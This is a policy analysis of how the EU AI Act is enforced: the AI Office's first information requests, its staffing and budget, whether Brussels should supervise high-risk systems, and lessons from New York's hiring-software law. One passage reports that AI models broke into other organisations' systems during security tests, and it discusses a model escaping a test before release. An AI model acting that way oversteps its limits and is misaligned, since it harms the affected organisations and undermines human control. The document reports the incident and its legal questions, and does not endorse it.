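These powers over models will rarely fix unfair hiring. A model that associates men with management jobs may cause the CV-ranking program to disadvantage women, but the model's provider has not necessarily broken any of the duties for models. The firm that uses the model for hiring has to test the finished program and correct it.

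### The first requests and the first investigation

The European Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Before August, some smaller providers had been forthcoming in this dialogue but larger ones were hesitant to share information, according to an official quoted in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

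The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia got a letter. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies, and such requests do not mean that it suspects a breach.

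A more difficult case arose after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

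Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market. On a strict reading, the Act does not cover a model that escapes from a test before its release, however much damage it does. But the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached a real company's computers. The AI companies could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials and that they never intended one. The exclusion is also weaker for a model that is already on sale, because new tests of it take place after its release.

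The case shows that the Office may know little without outside help. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

Neither the requests nor the reported investigation says much yet about how the Office will supervise high-risk systems, because both concern models.

### Staff and money

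Estimates of the AI Office's capacity depend on which staff are counted. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people in July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a figure of more than 40, out of over 140 staff in the whole Office, in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Uuk reports that the *New York Times* put the unit at about 40 in late September.

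The regulation and compliance unit also works on enforcement. The two units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more positions during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills them all, the units will have about 111 staff.

Some of the new staff will have to deal with the systems that the Omnibus moved to Brussels. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Office planned to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can try out new systems under supervision. It is unclear how many of these 53 are among the 40 positions expected in 2027. The title of Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* suggests that the Office is also having trouble filling jobs.

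The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts. They can advise on difficult questions, but they have other jobs and cannot replace permanent inspectors.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU budget. The Office can recover the cost of an investigation only from a company that broke the rules. Fines go into the general EU budget, so the Office has no financial incentive to impose them.

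Article 70 requires national authorities to have adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanent experts in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but the Act sets no minimum number. Member States must report on these resources every two years. Their next reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems begin, which leaves little time to recruit if they show a shortage of staff.

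### Should Brussels supervise these systems?

Lawmakers justified central supervision mainly on grounds of coherence. The AI Office already supervises the models, and the Commission supervises the largest platforms. An official who has read a model's documentation can understand a hiring assistant built on that model much faster than 27 national teams that have not, and the company has to explain its product only once.

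Central supervision also prevents a weak authority from becoming responsible for a powerful company just because the company has its EU office in that authority's country. Under the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads cross-border cases. Many of the largest technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's authority became responsible for them, and critics have complained for years that its cases took too long.

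The strongest argument against giving the AI Office exclusive power is that national authorities cannot take over when it is too busy to act. If the Office does not examine the hiring assistant, the Portuguese authority can only ask it to act and wait up to four months for an explanation. It cannot pursue the provider itself. Delays at the Office therefore affect cases in every country, whereas under a shared system a slow national authority would delay only the cases in its own.

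Critics can also question the Office's independence. Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently, but the Act defines "AI Office" as the Commission, whose leaders also make industrial and trade policy. According to the European Commission, the Office has a unit for excellence in AI and robotics as well as units for compliance and safety, so it both promotes and supervises the industry. The *New York Times* reported in September that the Commission's leaders were still undecided about regulating AI more strongly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. An investigator deciding whether a program discriminates should not have to weigh such harm.

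The Commission can reply that it has fined some of the world's largest companies under competition law despite the same pressures, and that the Court of Justice can review its decisions. Small national authorities can also be vulnerable to pressure, especially from a company that employs thousands of people in their country.

Central supervision makes most sense for faults that are the same everywhere, such as a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is an AI. It makes less sense for a hiring assistant whose effects depend on each employer's settings and applicants, because the evidence is local and the national authority still supervises the employers. Lawmakers could have reduced this problem by letting a national authority act against the provider whenever the AI Office declined to act or missed the four-month deadline.

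### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software relies on an authority that rarely looks for breaches. Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software in advance.

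For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Employers make this judgment themselves and do not have to publish it. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

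The published audits may also be unusually favourable. In nearly all of them, each group's selection rate was at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. An employer with a worse result could stop using the software, or conclude that the law did not cover it, and publish nothing.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring software in about two years. So few complaints were weak evidence that employers were complying, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches when they reviewed the same companies.

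The auditors called the 17 breaches only potential, and one company could account for several of them. But both reviews covered the same companies, so the gap between one and 17 depended mostly on how carefully the reviewers looked.

Low fines were probably not the main problem. The fine is at most $500 for the first breach and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate breach. An employer that used untested software every day for a year could owe as much as $546,500. Even a fine that large is unlikely to deter employers if the department doesn't discover breaches.

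The AI Act avoids some of New York's weaknesses because providers must register the Annex III systems they consider exempt, and authorities can investigate without waiting for a complaint. But private employers do not have to register their use of high-risk systems, and the Act sets no target for how often authorities must inspect.

Employers in the EU will also have to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps decide about them. That would make complaints more likely, but New York employers had a similar duty and the students found notices from only 13. A European authority could repeat the students' exercise in the first months of 2028 by applying for a few hundred jobs and noting which employers disclose their software. It wouldn't need access to source code or an AI specialist, and it would get a list of employers to question first.
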